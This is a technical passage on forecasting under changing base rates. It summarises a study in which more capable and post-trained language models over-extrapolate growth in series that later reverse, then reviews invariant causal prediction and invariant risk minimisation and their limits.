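When the records contain no suitable change, a developer can simulate one. In the most extensive study of this kind on language models, *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that often grow fast and then fall.

The models gave five percentiles for each future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so lower is better. They calculated the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their positions on a general capability index. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

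| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Game worlds, shortest range | +0.67 |
| Game worlds, longest range | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| House prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations | −0.59 |

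The game worlds came from Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build empires. The researchers had computer players compete against one another, froze each game at a chosen turn, and gave the models a written report of it. No model could have read about the outcomes, because the researchers had generated the games themselves. The models forecast six quantities. Four of them, including the size of a treasury, often fell later in the game. In the longest-range forecasts, more capable models did worse on all four and better on the other two, though only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

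To find out what caused the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 epidemics from a standard equation for the spread of disease. The models saw 60 days of numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A simulated public-health measure slowed transmission between days 70 and 149, so every epidemic turned down within the forecast window. The control series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The main text reports a correlation of +0.61 for the control series, but an appendix calls it null at every range. Either way, a drop after steady growth did not put the more capable models at a disadvantage.

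More capable models detected the fast growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, while their 10th percentiles stayed about as accurate as those of other models. When growth reversed, the high percentiles were far too high. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that currency reform might stop the inflation but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

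Every synthetic epidemic turned down, so any model that forecast continued growth was bound to do badly. Merrill and colleagues did not test series in which fast growth continued, where the same forecasts might have been the best. They also chose the house prices, COVID-19 cases and hyperinflations knowing that a break had occurred. The house price series covered 19 US metropolitan areas up to December 2005, shortly before the crash that the mortgage models failed to predict.

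The measles data are better evidence because the researchers used every season with adequate records from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity, which gave them 1,339 series. The models received the first 12 weeks of case numbers from each season. Influenza cases, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

Most of the measles forecasts made sixteen weeks ahead were too low. On average, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%, but their average scores were worse because some of their forecasts were far too high, and this score has no upper limit.

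Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date reversed the COVID-19 result, so that more capable models did better, and naming the city removed their disadvantage on house prices. These labels may also have helped the models recall what happened, since their training text described both the pandemic and the crash. Saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease revealed less, and it reduced the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models tested. Naming the hyperinflations made no difference, although four models asked about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

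The study also compared versions of Llama 3.1 to separate the effects of size and post-training. Each version continued 100 synthetic epidemics and 100 straight-line series as plain lists of numbers. These are the median scores for forecasts 210 days ahead.

| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, pretrained only | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
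| 405B, pretrained only | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Greater size also increased the error without post-training. The straight-line series had no drop, so this comparison can't show whether the growth or the reversal was responsible. Meta's post-training combines several methods, and the experiment doesn't identify which ones increased the error.

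Yes-or-no scoring did not reveal the problem. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues then converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities that each value would exceed its median across the simulated worlds. For the four quantities that often fell, the same forecasts gave a correlation between capability and performance of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the full score.

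The Brier score limits the penalty for each question, so it may not reflect how far a forecast overshoots. Suppose 200 measles cases occur, and two models put their 90th percentiles at 5,000 and 50,000. Both may give the same probability to more than 1,000 cases and so get the same Brier score on that question. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 480 for the first model and 4,980 for the second. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score that covers the whole distribution alongside yes-or-no results.

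These experiments show models extending a growth trend in the prompt too far, but do not show them learning the outcome rates of their training period. A model that relied more on how epidemics usually end would have done better. The two errors may need opposite remedies, since the first comes from relying too much on recent numbers and the second from relying too much on old rates.

The design is still useful for detecting the base-rate error. A developer could generate cases from a known rule, train the model on a period with 30% positive outcomes, then test it on a period with 60% and the same signs. A control run would keep the rate at 30%, and a third run would change the signs but not the rate. Comparing the three would show which kind of change the model can handle. However, developers simulate only the changes they think of, and, as with the bank analysts' house price scenarios, the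 results don't show how likely those changes are.

### Relations that hold across periods

A developer can try to build a model only from relations that have held in every past period, instead of testing a finished model. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposes a method for this called invariant causal prediction. Researchers take data from several environments, which can be experiments, places or periods. For each possible set of inputs, they test whether the same equation, with the same distribution of errors, fits every environment. They then select the inputs that appear in every set that passes. If the assumptions hold, these inputs are very likely to be direct causes of the outcome.

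In the clinic, fever fails the test because the chance that a patient with a fever has flu differs between autumn and January. Living with an infected person passes the test if flu became more common only because more patients lived with someone who had it.

The method assumes that nothing that differs between environments acts directly on the outcome, which excludes cases where the base rate changes for reasons outside the model's inputs. For example, a new strain that infects people more easily would raise the risk for exposed and unexposed patients alike. No set of inputs would then pass, and the method would select nothing. The clinic would at least know not to rely on any of its inputs to carry over to the next season.

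*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) adapts the method to time-ordered data. Its example looks for causes of changes in the euro-Swiss franc exchange rate, using monthly figures from 1999 to 2017 and nine candidate inputs on central bank policy and economic conditions. Tests for changes in the size of the errors could reject a model with no inputs, so detecting a break can depend on checking the spread of the errors as well as their average.

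Peters and colleagues choose among inputs that researchers have already measured, which doesn't suit images or text, where the individual inputs are pixels or words. Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, has a neural network learn its own features. It looks for features such that the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice, training minimises

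sum over environments of [ error + λ × (slope of error)² ]

where the slope measures how much the error in that environment would change if the classifier's output were scaled up or down slightly. It is zero when the shared scale is already the best for that environment. The constant λ sets how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy.

The main demonstration in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses digits coloured red or green. The correct label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment. It agrees with the colour 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A network trained on the pooled data does best by using colour, then fails when the link reverses. The difference between 80% and 90% is the only clue in the training data that colour is unreliable, and shuffling the environments together removes it.

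Researchers disagree about how many environments the method needs. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two were often enough in their experiments, although their theorem requires many more. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that in a simple linear setting, the number of environments must exceed the number of features whose link to the outcome can change. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the method's condition and has a lower training error than the stable one, so the method selects it. A mortgage lender whose data contained 20 unstable features would need records from at least 21 sufficiently different housing regimes, which no lender has.

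Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is worse. They constructed a predictor that looks almost perfectly stable in training but behaves like an ordinary model once conditions differ enough. If the unstable links reverse, it gets almost no answers right. This proves that such predictors exist, but not that training will usually find one. They also kept the outcome rate the same in every environment, so their theorems don't directly cover a change in the base rate. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of the method can miss simple stable relations even with unlimited data, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

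Better methods may need fewer periods, but any such method uses the changes in its data to learn which relations are stable, so it can't identify a relation that has held in every past period but will break in the next.

### Two worlds with the same past

No test on past data can rule out a future change in the base rate. Two worlds could have identical records up to today, with 30% of outcomes positive. The rate then stays at 30% in the first world but jumps to 60% tomorrow in the second. Any test calculated from the records gives the same result in both worlds, so a test that warns of the jump in the second also gives a false alarm in the first.

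No single forecast is best both when the base rate stays at 30% and when it jumps to 60%. A constant forecast of 30% is best if the rate stays the same, but adds 0.09 to the Brier score if it jumps. A forecast of 45% minimizes the worst-case increase, but adds 0.0225 in both cases. Choosing between them requires a judgment about how likely the jump is, and past records can't inform that judgment because they are the same whether or not the jump is coming.

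People rightly expect tomorrow's patients to resemble today's, despite having no proof. But a clinic has far more evidence about the rate under current conditions than about the chance that those conditions will end. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument, which applies to all prediction from experience, would rule out even reasonable expectations.

Arjovsky and colleagues accept a similar limit. They allow the inputs to change in many ways between environments but require the average outcome for given causes to stay the same, because prediction becomes impossible if that relation can change arbitrarily. Evidence from outside the outcome records, such as the growing share of mortgages that lenders sold, can help forecasters judge whether the relation will change.

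### Which tests would have warned

Past data can show how badly a model would do if a particular change happened. In the table, "yes" means the test could have revealed the dependence that later caused trouble, or would cause it if conditions changed. "In part" means the test could have revealed only some of the problem. In most cases nobody ran the tests, so these are judgements based on the records the developers had or could have obtained.

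The three models that predicted defaults, arrests and deaths all had some ability to distinguish higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, so they would have beaten a base-rate forecast. Retraining them on data with a different mix of outcomes would have shown how much their forecasts depended on the old rate, but not that the relationship between predictors and outcomes would also change. Simulating a fall in house prices with the mortgage models would have revealed large losses, but not the effect of weaker screening unless someone had thought to simulate that too.

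| Case | Base-rate comparison | Held-out period | Changed mix | Error by regime | Simulated break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that always holds shares | Yes | If the record includes a fall | Yes | If the record includes a fall | Yes |
| Subprime default models | No | In part | In part | No | In part |
| Chicago arrest models | No | No | In part | No | In part |
| Heart surgery risk score | No | No | In part | No | In part |
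| Language model trained on Polymarket questions | In part | If yes rates varied | Yes | If yes rates varied | Yes |
| Language models trained on share returns | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
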